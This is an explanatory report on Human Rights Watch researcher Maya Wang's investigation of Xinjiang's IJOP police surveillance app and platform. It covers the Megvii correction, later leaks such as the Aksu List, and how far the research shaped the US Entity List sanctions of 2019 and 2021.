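# Maya Wang's Xinjiang surveillance reporting and its influence on sanctions and the AI ethics debate

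## What the Xinjiang surveillance reports found

Maya Wang investigated how police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, use data to watch residents and choose whom to detain. She was then senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch (HRW), which documents human rights abuses and presses governments to act on them. She is now deputy director of its Asia Division, according to HRW's staff page, *Maya Wang*. Her Xinjiang work focused mainly on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that gathers information about residents and sends officers to investigate the people it flags.

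About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, according to a 2019 HRW figure. Since May 2014 the Chinese government has waged what it calls a Strike Hard Campaign against terrorism there, and the campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. By 2019, estimates that HRW considered credible put up to one million people in what it calls political education camps, which hold people without trial. The government calls them vocational training centres.

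Wang's role is clearest in the longest publication, Human Rights Watch's (HRW) *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), which has a note crediting her with the research and writing. The note also credits Seamus Tuohy, HRW's information security director, with guiding the technical work, and Sophie Richardson, its China director, with editing. The earlier releases name no author. The 2017 releases quote only Richardson, so credit for them belongs to HRW as a whole. The February 2018 release quotes Wang, who later said "we" put it together.

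Human Rights Watch's 2017 releases dealt with biometrics. In May it described a national police DNA database covering more than 40 million people, and tenders in which Xinjiang police sought sequencing equipment for large-scale profiling. In October, *China: Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017) described a national database of voice patterns and the purchase of collection systems by Xinjiang police. In December, *China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions* (2017) described a programme to take DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from every Xinjiang resident aged 12 to 65. Human Rights Watch first reported on the IJOP in February 2018, in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. Wang's report on the phone app that connects officials to the system came out on 2 May 2019.

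### How HRW examined the app

The February 2018 release was based on procurement notices, official posts and interviews, including some with people who had seen the IJOP running on office computers. HRW learned from these sources what kinds of data the system took in and that it produced lists of names, but found only scattered hints about why people were listed. HRW could expect to learn more from the app, because a program written for police officers has to contain the forms they fill in.

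Wang came across the app while looking for material on the IJOP. Anyone could download it at the time, and HRW saved a copy in early 2018. In the Human Rights Watch interview *China's 'Big Brother' App*, she recalled that Tuohy first sent her files of Chinese phrases extracted from the program. She could make out "religious atmosphere" and "package delivery", but not how the phrases related to each other. In late 2018, HRW therefore hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app and learn from its code what it does and what data it asks for. HRW's copy was version 2.1.2.7762, dated 20 November 2017.

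Cure53's engineers could not read Chinese and Wang could not read code, so they worked through the app's source code together. Some terms also required local knowledge. The app listed "followers of Six Lines" as suspicious, and only an informant in Xinjiang could explain that the lines stood for religious scholars whom the authorities considered threatening. The team rebuilt dozens of the app's screens from the source code, and HRW published them. A man who knew the app, and whom HRW had interviewed for the 2018 release, recognised it when HRW showed him the screens.

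HRW had stronger evidence than the account of one anonymous witness. Every app carries a digital certificate that serves as its developer's signature. This app's certificate matched that of another app, found on a Chinese government website, that Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC) had officially released. When HBFEC built the IJOP app, it was wholly owned by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. Another CETC subsidiary supplied the IJOP itself. Because the certificate could identify only the app's maker, HRW relied on official posts for evidence of its use, including one cited in the report's original edition about a training session on the app in Karakax County in February 2017.

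HRW had no username or password and chose not to connect to the IJOP's servers. Some pages would not load as a result, so Wang described those from the source code alone. The team saw no live police records, only two mock cases in the code. The app can therefore show what officers were told to look for, but not how often they found it or what they did next. The central system, which selects people to flag, remained "largely a black box".

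Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) grades findings about the app as proven, assumed or unclear. It grades as proven that the app received electricity data from headquarters and recorded blood type and political views. It lists a database for mapping wifi networks as assumed and a feature for scanning book titles as unclear. Wang also hedged the wifi finding in her own text.

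### How the IJOP works

Part of the IJOP's data comes from cameras, including ones with facial recognition, and from checkpoints, petrol stations and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors", which record the codes of people's phones without their knowledge as they walk through. Officials collect the rest of the data, much of it during home visits, and the app is one of the tools they use to enter it.

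An officer recording someone in the app first selects a setting, such as a home visit, the street or a political education camp, then enters details ranging from height and blood type to political affiliation. In several of these settings, the app also prompts the officer to record whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types" that call for special attention. Some types are explicitly religious, such as unofficial imams, people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others concern foreign travel, earlier detention or a relative's sentence. Many describe habits that most people would find odd at most, such as giving up a smartphone, avoiding the neighbours and the front door, or selling everything and moving away for no apparent reason. Knowing "welding and how to make explosives" is one of the few entries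 clearly connected to violence.

Officers can also file reports on their own initiative when a person, vehicle, object or event looks suspicious to them. They describe what they saw, log the location and any identifying number, and attach photographs or recordings.

Wang thought a third group of tasks, the "investigative missions", was the most revealing because the central system, rather than the officer, starts them. The system sends an officer an alert about a particular person or vehicle. The officer investigates, fills in a feedback form and notes whether the matter needs further police investigation. HRW found missions for people who had stayed abroad "too long", for phones and cars that the system had lost track of, and for people whose relatives had opened a new phone account.

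A mission can be as mundane as asking about unusual electricity use. The officer receives an alert with the meter reading and dates, asks the person about it, and picks an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation, which counts as suspicious. In other missions, the officer searches the person's phone. The app lists 51 network tools as suspect, including WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram, Skype and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic. As HRW pointed out, no Chinese law makes it a crime for individuals to use these tools. Much of the other behaviour that triggers alerts is not a crime either.

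One case from HRW's interviews illustrates how a trigger could lead to detention, though HRW did not establish that the IJOP flagged it. Aylin, a pseudonym for a student living abroad, said that an official telephoned her mother and asked how long she had had her number. Her mother said eleven years, and the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. Frightened, her mother accidentally ended the call, then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Aylin said the authorities detained her mother and brother two days later for buying the card and using it to call her. HRW's press release adds that, according to Aylin, her mother was in a political education camp. In the IJOP app, a phone registered to someone else is itself a trigger. An officer would receive the registered owner's details, ask the reason for the mismatch, and record whether the person seemed suspicious and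 whether the police should investigate further.

The app provides the least evidence about the last step, from being flagged to being detained. Its code does list three actions for people flagged at checkpoints: collect their information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. But the evidence that flags led to the camps comes mainly from the February 2018 release. Two people told HRW that they had watched the IJOP generate lists of people for the police to round up. Two work reports by local teams of officials used the phrase "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Officials also weighed the IJOP's data against other information, such as a person's conduct in political study meetings, so a flag alone did not determine the outcome.

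HRW reported restrictions on movement as well as detentions. A man whom HRW called Alim said he had moved about freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre, until an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him to keep away from public places and that "they update the list every day". HRW described the checkpoints and the IJOP as working together like a set of invisible fences, which confined some people to their home district and barred others from leaving the country.

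### Who the system covers, and how simple much of it is

As far as HRW could tell, the IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, which later accounts often leave out. Data on petrol purchases and electricity use come from the whole population, and local governments told officials to gather information from "everyone in every household". Some of the triggers are religious, but most mention neither religion nor ethnicity. In the report, Wang wrote that the findings "suggest" universal coverage; HRW stated it as fact in the press release.

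Authorities can collect data on everyone, under rules about petrol or phone cards that are neutral as written, and still use it in a campaign that treats people very differently. An Urumqi businessman gave HRW a form he had to complete for the IJOP in 2017, which asked whether he was a Uyghur and how many times a day he prayed. Another interviewee had seen a screen in a neighbourhood office that listed every Uyghur in the district and whether each was trusted. The mass detentions that HRW documented were of Turkic Muslims.

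The technology was also less advanced than its builders advertised. CETC had announced in 2016 that it would build a big data program to predict terrorism. In the app, Wang found what looked mostly like simple conditional statements ("if a, then b"). For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, that person was to be investigated. Such a rule needs a large database but no artificial intelligence. HRW could not see the central system, so Wang left open how far it used more sophisticated analysis.

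This was a more cautious position than HRW had taken fourteen months earlier, when it called the IJOP a predictive policing program "based on big data analysis". "Predictive policing" is still a fair description, because it means using data to choose whom the police should investigate before they have established any crime, and a simple rule can do that as well as a sophisticated one. The 2018 release includes a police researcher's example of a simple rule from an unnamed data platform in Jiashi County, in which officers visit a farmer who normally buys 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly buys 15.

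Rules like these create a lot of work because someone has to follow up each alert. Wang called the system "crude and labor-intensive". One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP that their eyes were red. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so it monitored the people carrying out the surveillance as well.

### What HRW asked of other governments

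HRW called on China to shut down the IJOP and delete its data. It also urged other governments to impose targeted sanctions (visa bans and asset freezes) on Chen Quanguo and other senior officials linked to the Strike Hard Campaign. Its model was the US Global Magnitsky Act, under which the US Treasury freezes the assets of people and organizations held responsible for serious human rights abuse.

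HRW also wanted export controls that would deny surveillance technology to the Chinese government and to the companies that helped it commit abuses. It asked governments to add CETC and the other companies named in the report to their existing control lists. The US list is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which exports of US goods, software and technology need a licence. According to a note in the report, the department had already placed two of the companies, CETC and HBFEC, under export controls in August 2018 on national security grounds. The report also named Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary that had won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment to the IJOP.

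Human Rights Watch also asked the same governments to keep state-run institutions, including universities, from working with the Xinjiang police and with companies linked to the abuses, and to push for an international fact-finding mission that would report to the UN Human Rights Council. It was still asking for a stronger international response in August 2026, in *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026).

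## Challenges to the findings and the evidence that followed

### The Megvii error

HRW wanted governments to restrict exports to the companies named in its report, so a mistake about a company could do real damage. HRW made such a mistake in the edition of 2 May 2019, when it stated that the IJOP app used Face++, facial recognition software from the Beijing company Megvii, to compare people's faces with their identity photographs. It also listed Face++ with CETC, HBFEC, Baidu and Hikvision among the companies to which it addressed recommendations.

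Megvii had told HRW on 1 May that it had no relationship with the IJOP, and HRW included the denial. In a Bloomberg story that the Portland Press Herald carried, Megvii added that it did not know why its technology was in the app, and complained that HRW had not let it see the full report before publication. It acknowledged a contract with CETC, but said the licence was for e-government services such as paying bills. On 27 May it wrote to HRW again and said its access logs showed that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code.

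HRW checked and agreed. The Face++ code was in the app's log-in function and did not work, according to HRW's *Corrections* page. A note in the corrected report gives a plausible explanation: Megvii offers the code to developers on a public platform, and developers often leave dead code in an app. HRW published the correction in the first week of June and removed Face++ from its list of companies, but maintained that its recommendations applied to any company supplying public security technology in Xinjiang.

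HRW had found real code and wrongly concluded that the police were using it. Much of the rest of the report also depends on code, including the list of 36 person types, which comes from a page that the team could not load, so other features may also have been unused. The risk is smaller for most of them, such as a menu about mosque donations, because somebody had to write them specially for this app, whereas any developer could have pasted in Face++. One feature also matches an outside account. The code uses the number 913 for a crackdown on phone content, and HRW noted that a Kashgar resident had told the Financial Times about "913" crimes in an interview published in August 2018, nine months before the report. Only evidence of the system in use could show whether the police used the other features.

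After the correction, HRW still reported that the app could check a face against an identity photograph and compare the pictures on two documents, but it no longer said whose software did this. The correction did not affect HRW's evidence that HBFEC built the app or its account of the investigative missions. It also did not clear Megvii of police work in general. HRW cited the company's own website, which stated that it served the Ministry of Public Security and that 32 provincial and municipal police bureaus used its security system. *Uighur repression ‘turbocharged by technology,’ confidential documents show*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), later named Megvii among companies contributing to surveillance in Xinjiang.

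News outlets had spread the original claim widely, and they amended it in different ways. Bloomberg rewrote its story. The 6 June version, *Report shows sophistication of China mass surveillance*, reports the correction and no longer attributes the app's face matching to Megvii, but it also omits the company's contract with CETC. ABC News's *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019) now has an update note at the top. The trade publication Biometric Update, which had run *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*, published a second story in June, *Megvii cleared of supplying biometrics for Chinese surveillance app*. The copy in the Portland Press Herald still has the original claim.

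Some of the amendments made stronger claims than HRW had. HRW wrote that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it examined. The headline of Dai's South China Morning Post article, *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, omits both "seems" and the limit to one version. Megvii had a lot at stake in the wording. It was considering a share offering of up to $1 billion, and the US government was reportedly considering trade restrictions on it, according to Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*.

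### The Chinese government's replies

Chinese officials have mostly answered HRW by attacking its motives. In September 2018, when HRW published a 117-page report on detention and surveillance in Xinjiang, the foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said the organisation had always been full of prejudice. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that he declined to discuss the accusations. In January 2020 Geng dismissed another HRW report that he said he had not read, according to the Associated Press (2020).

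The report on the app drew even less of a response. HRW had written to CETC and HBFEC in February 2019, and to Chen Quanguo in March, to ask what data the app collected, from whom, and how the system identified "problematic" people. The companies had not replied when the report was published, and the Chinese government did not respond to later questions from Bloomberg or ABC News.

Xinjiang officials made a general case for the government's policies at a press conference on 21 December 2020. According to the transcript published by The New Dawn, *21st Press Conference by Xinjiang Uygur Autonomous Region on Xinjiang-related issues*, they said that separatists, extremists and terrorists had carried out thousands of attacks, killing many civilians and hundreds of police officers, and that there had been none for four years. They compared the camps to deradicalisation programmes in Britain and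 France. A Hotan cleric on the panel defended cameras in mosques by citing the 2014 murder of a senior imam, which he said would have been harder to solve without footage.

HRW acknowledged the violence in its 2019 report, citing the 2014 bombing of an Urumqi market, attacks claimed by the Turkistan Islamic Party, and Uyghurs who had joined armed groups in Syria. It objected that the government controls information about violence so tightly that outsiders can hardly check official accounts. Even if Xinjiang did go four years without attacks, this is poor evidence that the IJOP in particular prevented them, because the authorities were also detaining people en masse and building police stations on street corners.

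The app provides a better test, and some of it fits the official case. Officers check phones for violent recordings, and the person types include relatives of people who blew themselves up. HRW linked the mission on people returning from abroad to official fears about returning jihadists. But HRW found the word "terrorism" on only one page, the feedback form for phone checks under operation 913, and concluded that gathering information on genuine terrorism was not a central goal. The word count alone is weak support for that conclusion, because officers could be looking for terrorists under other labels, and preventing attacks means relying on signs that appear beforehand.

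The dispute is about what counts as a sign of extremism. The UN human rights office examined the relevant laws in its assessment of Xinjiang (OHCHR, 2022). A 2017 regional regulation lists 15 "primary expressions of extremification", including irregular beards, refusing public services such as television, and undermining family planning policy. An earlier list of 75 signs, which local authorities reportedly began distributing in December 2014, included suddenly giving up drinking and smoking.

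Several of the app's person types closely resemble these entries, such as having too many children or being unwilling to "enjoy policies that benefit the people". An officer who records such things is therefore countering extremism by the government's definition. OHCHR answered that many of these signs may reflect only religious practice, opinion or personal choice, and that Chinese law refers to "extremism" where UN documents specify violent extremism.

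Even the government's broad definition does not cover everything in the app. One person type applies when the data officials themselves collected on a home visit lacks an electricity meter number. Others apply to anyone who has moved into or out of a district. These entries make more sense as a way to track a whole population than as signs of extremism.

### How integrated and powerful the system is

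Another challenge comes from researchers who accept that the surveillance is abusive but doubt that it works as smoothly as many accounts imply. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg wrote the main study, ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which draws on some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from across China, dated between 2004 and May 2020. They found that coordination between the many systems was "partial at best" and that the systems' effectiveness was uncertain. They also concluded that surveillance in China differed dramatically in execution and scale from surveillance elsewhere.

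Procurement notices are good evidence of what governments buy, but not of how well it works. The study also covers the whole country, whereas HRW thought that Xinjiang had gone furthest. The study therefore cannot settle how well the IJOP works, but some of HRW's own evidence is consistent with its findings. HRW did not know whether the IJOP was connected to police systems elsewhere in China, but one menu suggested that it was not. An officer looking for someone the system had lost could record that the person had left Xinjiang, which a connected system would presumably have recorded already. Officials also used at least two other apps, one for home visits and one for migrant workers, to collect data that local governments said went into the IJOP.

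People did much of this work by hand. Baimurat Zhumgay, a former contract police assistant, told ABC News in March 2019 that his job had been to stop people in the street and take down their personal information. He did not know what the police did with it. The Chinese government denied that he had worked for the police.

In mid-2019, a Xinjiang official who had helped carry out the IJOP's tasks told Human Rights Watch that in the early days the police would detain anyone whom officials marked as suspicious, but that officials later rarely marked anyone (Human Rights Watch, 2020). If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes, they would fill in the form and leave. They had too many tasks to do any of them seriously. The official also said that arrest quotas led officers to pick up drunks, people who quarrelled with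 neighbours and people they thought lazy, and to accuse them of extremism.

This is one person's testimony, but it shifts the argument over sophistication from how well the system predicts to how officials use it. A system filled with careless answers will predict poorly, but it can still do great harm if the police need names to meet a quota. Careless answers can also spare a person, as when a tired official writes that everything is fine. Wang was similarly sceptical of the technology's value, calling predictive policing platforms a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression.

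Other evidence suggests that the system was becoming more integrated. Government documents from 2018 and 2019 described officials using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and, in Turpan, to choose politically reliable people for a programme that sent Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 showed that CETC had built an IJOP outside Xinjiang, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). HRW called this preliminary evidence and did not know how the Yinchuan system was used. Like ChinaFile's notices, these documents are more reliable evidence of plans and purchases than of results.

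Journalists often made the technology sound more impressive than HRW's findings warranted. Bloomberg's story opened by saying that HRW considered the surveillance "more sophisticated than previously known", and kept that line after the Megvii correction. HRW had written that the IJOP might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. DW's *Uighur detentions 'turbocharged' by technology* (2020) describes a computer program selecting people for arrest, whereas HRW described officials evaluating the people the program flagged. HRW shares some of the blame, because its own release opened with a big data program that "selects" people for possible detention, and the word "turbocharged" came from Wang.

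### The Aksu List

The app had provided little evidence about how a flag led to detention. HRW found more in a leaked spreadsheet, "List of IJOP Trainees", which it described in December 2020 and called the Aksu List. The list names over 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom the authorities had detained in political education camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. For each person, it gives a date of detention, a reason, and the batch in which the IJOP flagged them.

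One entry concerns a woman HRW called Ms. T. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and officials had recorded their length to the second. HRW phoned the number and reached her sister, who said that the police had interrogated Ms. T around the date on the list and had asked Ms. T about her.

The list came from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster that the US government then funded. It had obtained the file from an anonymous person in Xinjiang in late 2018 and passed it to HRW in August 2020. Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention* confirms that it was the supplier. HRW's checks produced mixed results:

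- Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of immediate relatives.
- HRW found 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat, and most of the accounts appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.
- Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official court blacklist, a rate similar to that for another leaked list.
- A search of court verdicts for 20 people with listed crimes found nothing, though the database is far from complete.

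Two outside experts also judged the list authentic. Other material from the same source contained location data from inside a building complex that an Australian think tank had identified as a camp. Together, these checks make a forgery unlikely. But nobody has identified the sender, and HRW withheld the exact location and some figures to protect that person, so other researchers cannot repeat all the work.

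The reasons for detention on the list match many of the app's categories. People were in camps for using a phone registered to someone else, going "off-grid", making the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, or having foreign software. Officials were evidently acting on these categories, which largely answers the doubt that the Megvii error had raised. HRW also published screenshots that a Xinjiang official had taken of the app with data in it.

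About 10 per cent of the people were on the list for "terrorism" or "extremism". Roughly four in five of these were there because of a relative, and the rest because they had downloaded or shared banned content. Officials did not accuse any of them of violence. HRW took this as evidence against the claim that the IJOP targets criminals "with precision". The inference is reasonable, but under the government's stated policy, courts handle serious cases and the centres take minor ones, so a list of camp detainees would probably include few people accused of violence anyway. The reasons people were listed are stronger evidence against precision. They include being "born after the 1980s" and, in one case, not paying rent on farmland.

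The list is also evidence of who suffered under a system that collects data on everyone. HRW was confident that everyone on it was Uyghur, in a part of Aksu where Uyghurs make up about 80 per cent of the population. The list cannot show how many people the IJOP flagged and officials then left alone.

CETC and the Xinjiang police did not answer calls about the findings, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. Officials also did not mention the Aksu List at their press conference twelve days after HRW's release.

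### Other leaks and the UN assessment

At that press conference, officials did attack the Karakax List, a leaked file dated around June 2019 that assesses whether detainees with relatives abroad should remain in detention. The file mentions the IJOP repeatedly, which suggests that officials used the system to decide on releases as well as detentions. The officials said that Adrian Zenz, a researcher who had analysed the list, had fabricated it. They also said that most of the people on it were residents of the county leading normal lives, and that a very small number had received "vocational education and training". They thereby conceded that the list includes real residents and that some had been in the centres. How many had been there, and why, remains in dispute.

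Other organisations published two larger leaks. In 2019, ICIJ published the China Cables, confidential government documents that include police bulletins on people the IJOP had flagged. They support HRW's claim that the system's flags contributed to detentions, and they did not come from HRW. The BBC released the Xinjiang Police Files in 2022, after Zenz had analysed them. IPAC, an international campaign group that Zenz advises, says in its *Statement on the Release of the Xinjiang Police Files* that they show orders to shoot escapees and many arrests for ordinary expressions of Muslim faith. The files are better evidence about the camps and the grounds for detention than about the IJOP. They are independent of HRW but not entirely independent of the Karakax List, since Zenz analysed both.

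OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022 and concluded that the abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity. Its analysis of the laws rests on Chinese legal texts, so that part would stand even if every leaked file were false. The analysis also complicates HRW's 2019 argument that many of the surveillance practices had no apparent basis in Chinese law and seemed to violate it. OHCHR found that counter-terrorism law gives the police far-reaching powers to collect and keep personal and biometric data. The two positions are compatible if those powers apply only to suspects, as HRW argued, but OHCHR also found the definitions of terrorism and extremism so vague that it is hard to rule anyone out as a suspect.

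Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that China's mission to the UN in Geneva said OHCHR's assessment presumed guilt and relied on lies from "anti-China forces". China also gave OHCHR its own report on terrorism in Xinjiang, according to Ghana News Agency's *China firmly opposes OHCHR’s “assessment” of human rights in Xinjiang*. Two years later, OHCHR said that "many problematic laws and policies" remained and called for full investigations of alleged abuses, including torture, according to ISHR (2024), a human rights group in Geneva. OHCHR has given no substantive public update on its monitoring since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

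The newest research concerns imprisonment and families. HRW cites a May 2026 Financial Times analysis that found Xinjiang appears to have the world's highest prison capacity relative to its population. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the Xinjiang Victims Database, an international group, that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of detentions. Both are independent of HRW, but neither is about the IJOP. HRW says that some camps appear to have closed, but that hundreds of thousands of people remain in prison and mass surveillance continues. It gives no new details of how the IJOP operates. The copy of the app that HRW examined dates from November 2017 and the Aksu List from late 2018, so the best evidence on the system describes it at the height of the detentions.

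## Whether the reporting led to the US sanctions

On 7 October 2019, five months after HRW published Wang's report on the app, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese bodies to the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. This was close to what HRW had asked for. Twenty of the bodies belonged to the police: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu develop artificial intelligence, iFlytek makes voice recognition software, Xiamen Meiya Pico extracts data from phones, and Yixin Science and Technology reportedly analysed data for the authorities.

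HRW's earlier research on DNA collection helped to start a review of the Xinjiang police, but no public document connects the app report to the choice of which companies were listed.

### The rule and its standard of evidence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the decision as a regulation, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than proof in court, and its wording does not stop the committee from relying on journalists or human rights organisations.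 The committee can add an entity by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

The licence requirement took effect on 9 October. The bureau would consider a few categories of items case by case, including some medical products, and would normally refuse everything else. In the rule, it accused the police of committing abuses and the companies of enabling them. But it gave one general reason for all 28 listings, cited no sources and did not describe what any of the companies had done. Export control rules are exempt from the usual public consultation, so the bureau never had to publish its evidence for comment.

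The Commerce Department had never before listed anyone explicitly for human rights abuses, according to *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) made a narrower claim. It thought this was the first use of the list against companies accused of rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules.

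### From DNA research to the police listings

The clearest link between HRW and the listing is the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US commission of legislators and officials that monitors human rights in China. On 9 May 2018 its chairs, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross about American technology that Chinese police had obtained. In the letter, released as *Chairs Ask Commerce Secretary Ross About Sale of Surveillance Technology* (CECC, 2018), they wrote that HRW "and other organizations" had identified Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company, as selling DNA sequencers to police across China. They asked how the company had got past export controls and whether the department was discussing limits on "Xinjiang Public Security and related entities" as end users.

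The department replied that the sequencers had a legitimate use. Rubio raised this at a hearing on 26 July 2018, transcribed in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Surveillance, Suppression, and Mass Detention* (2019). Anthony Christino, who directed the bureau's foreign policy division, explained that the department could control either an item or its recipients. He thought controls on sequencers would be problematic, because scientists and doctors also used them and factories all over the world made them, including in China. But he said the department was reviewing whether the evidence justified putting the police (the public security bureaus) on the Entity List, "as a result of the information raised to us by this commission".

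Another official at the hearing, Kelley Currie, a US ambassador at the United Nations, cited HRW by name. She mentioned its finding that Chinese officials had deceptively taken many DNA samples as part of a supposed health campaign. She noted that the report was HRW's and not the government's, but said that since it was in her testimony, "we must find it somewhat credible".

Rubio and Smith wrote to Ross again on 12 September 2018, in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs Urge Commerce Secretary to Expand U.S. “Entity List”* (2018). They recalled Christino's statement, asked for a timetable, and urged the department to list government and security bodies in Xinjiang and any businesses profiting from the region's security spending. Just under thirteen months later, 20 police bodies were on the list. Exporters needed a licence to supply them with anything covered by US export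 rules, including DNA sequencers, which the department had not restricted as such.

HRW can fairly be said to have influenced the review of the police, because the chairs cited its research, an official credited the chairs' commission with prompting the review, and the department then listed the bodies it had been reviewing. But HRW was one of several contributors. In the May letter, the chairs also cited Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, on internet filtering software, and attributed their account of the abuses in Xinjiang to human rights organisations and media reports in general. At the hearing, Rubio submitted Adrian Zenz's study of tenders for building camps. The September letter does not mention HRW. Anyone who wanted to punish abuses in Xinjiang would probably have considered the Xinjiang police even without HRW's research.

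Wang's best-known work, the report on the IJOP app, came out too late to have prompted the review, which Christino had disclosed nine months earlier, before HRW hired Cure53 to analyze the app. The February 2018 release on the IJOP is a likelier influence. At the hearing, Rubio described the platform as an algorithm that in essence decided whom to put in camps, but he did not name his source. The app report may have strengthened the case before the committee voted in 2019, but no published evidence shows that it did.

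### The evidence against the companies

HRW's influence on which companies the US sanctioned is harder to find. The table compares what HRW had reported about each company with the US action.

| Company | HRW's reporting | US listing |
|---|---|---|
| Hebei Far East (HBFEC) | Developed the IJOP app | August 2018, on military grounds |
| Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi | Supplied the IJOP | July 2021, over Xinjiang |
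| Hikvision | Won a contract to supply IJOP equipment | October 2019 |
| iFlytek | Worked with police on voice recognition | October 2019 |
| Megvii | Linked to the app in error, corrected June 2019 | October 2019 |
| Baidu | Among the companies HRW addressed in May 2019 | Not among the October 2019 or July 2021 additions |
| Dahua, SenseTime, Yitu, Meiya Pico, Yixin | Not among the companies HRW addressed in May 2019 | October 2019 |

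A committee working from HRW's report would probably have started with the companies closest to the IJOP. HRW noted that HBFEC was already on the Entity List, but for a different reason. In *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused the company of illicitly procuring technology for unauthorised military use in China. The same rule covered four research institutes of its parent, CETC, and several of their subsidiaries. The rule did not mention Xinjiang, and it took effect nine months before HRW named HBFEC as the app's developer.

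HRW had identified Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, a CETC subsidiary, as the supplier of the IJOP, but the committee left it out of the October 2019 additions to the Entity List. Commerce added it only on 12 July 2021, along with 13 others, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021). The stated reason was almost word for word the one from 2019. HRW had published the Aksu List seven months earlier, with new evidence that the system's flags contributed to detentions, but the bureau again cited no sources. The public evidence does not show that this publication led to the listing.

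Other people had meanwhile built much of the public case against Hikvision and Dahua. Rubio named both at the July 2018 hearing and said they had reportedly won more than $1.2 billion in government surveillance contracts. In an October 2019 review of the public evidence, CSIS credited the New York Times with reporting that the two companies had built a facial recognition system to identify ethnic minorities and had begun to phase it out in 2018. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, carried a New York Times passage about a letter to President Donald Trump's advisers in which more than 40 lawmakers called for tighter export controls and cited Hikvision and Dahua.

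CSIS cited separate allegations against most of the other companies. SenseTime had reportedly supplied software for smart glasses that let police identify people in a crowd. Reports linked Meiya Pico to an app that police used to copy data from phones during street checks. The New York Times was also investigating the Xinjiang police directly. On 22 May 2019 it described a system in Kashgar that could call up live video from any surveillance camera in the city. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page lists the story among the paper's nominated work. The committee could therefore have met its standard of evidence for most of these companies without HRW's reporting or any intelligence of its own.

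iFlytek is the main exception. CSIS described the company as a supplier of voiceprint technology to police in Xinjiang and the developer of a pilot system for recognising targeted voices in phone calls. It attributed this only to "reporting", but HRW had published both points, with the company's name, in its October 2017 release on voice biometrics. If HRW's research contributed to the listing of any one company, iFlytek is the best candidate.

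The US government listed Megvii four months after HRW had withdrawn its claim about the app. The government may have had other grounds, since the company advertised its police work on its own website. It may also have relied on the original accusation about Face++, which CSIS was still repeating in October 2019. The rule does not describe any company's conduct, so Megvii could not learn from it whether the mistaken claim had counted against the company.

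### Why October 2019

None of this evidence explains why the department acted when it did, more than fourteen months after Christino had disclosed the review. Trade might explain the timing. US and Chinese officials were due to meet in Washington on 10 October to try to settle a trade war, and *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the listing as coming "on the eve" of the talks. The department had already listed the telecoms company Huawei in May and five Chinese supercomputing bodies in June, and the new listing added several of China's best-known AI companies. China's foreign ministry dismissed the abuse allegations as "made-up pretexts" for interference, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019).

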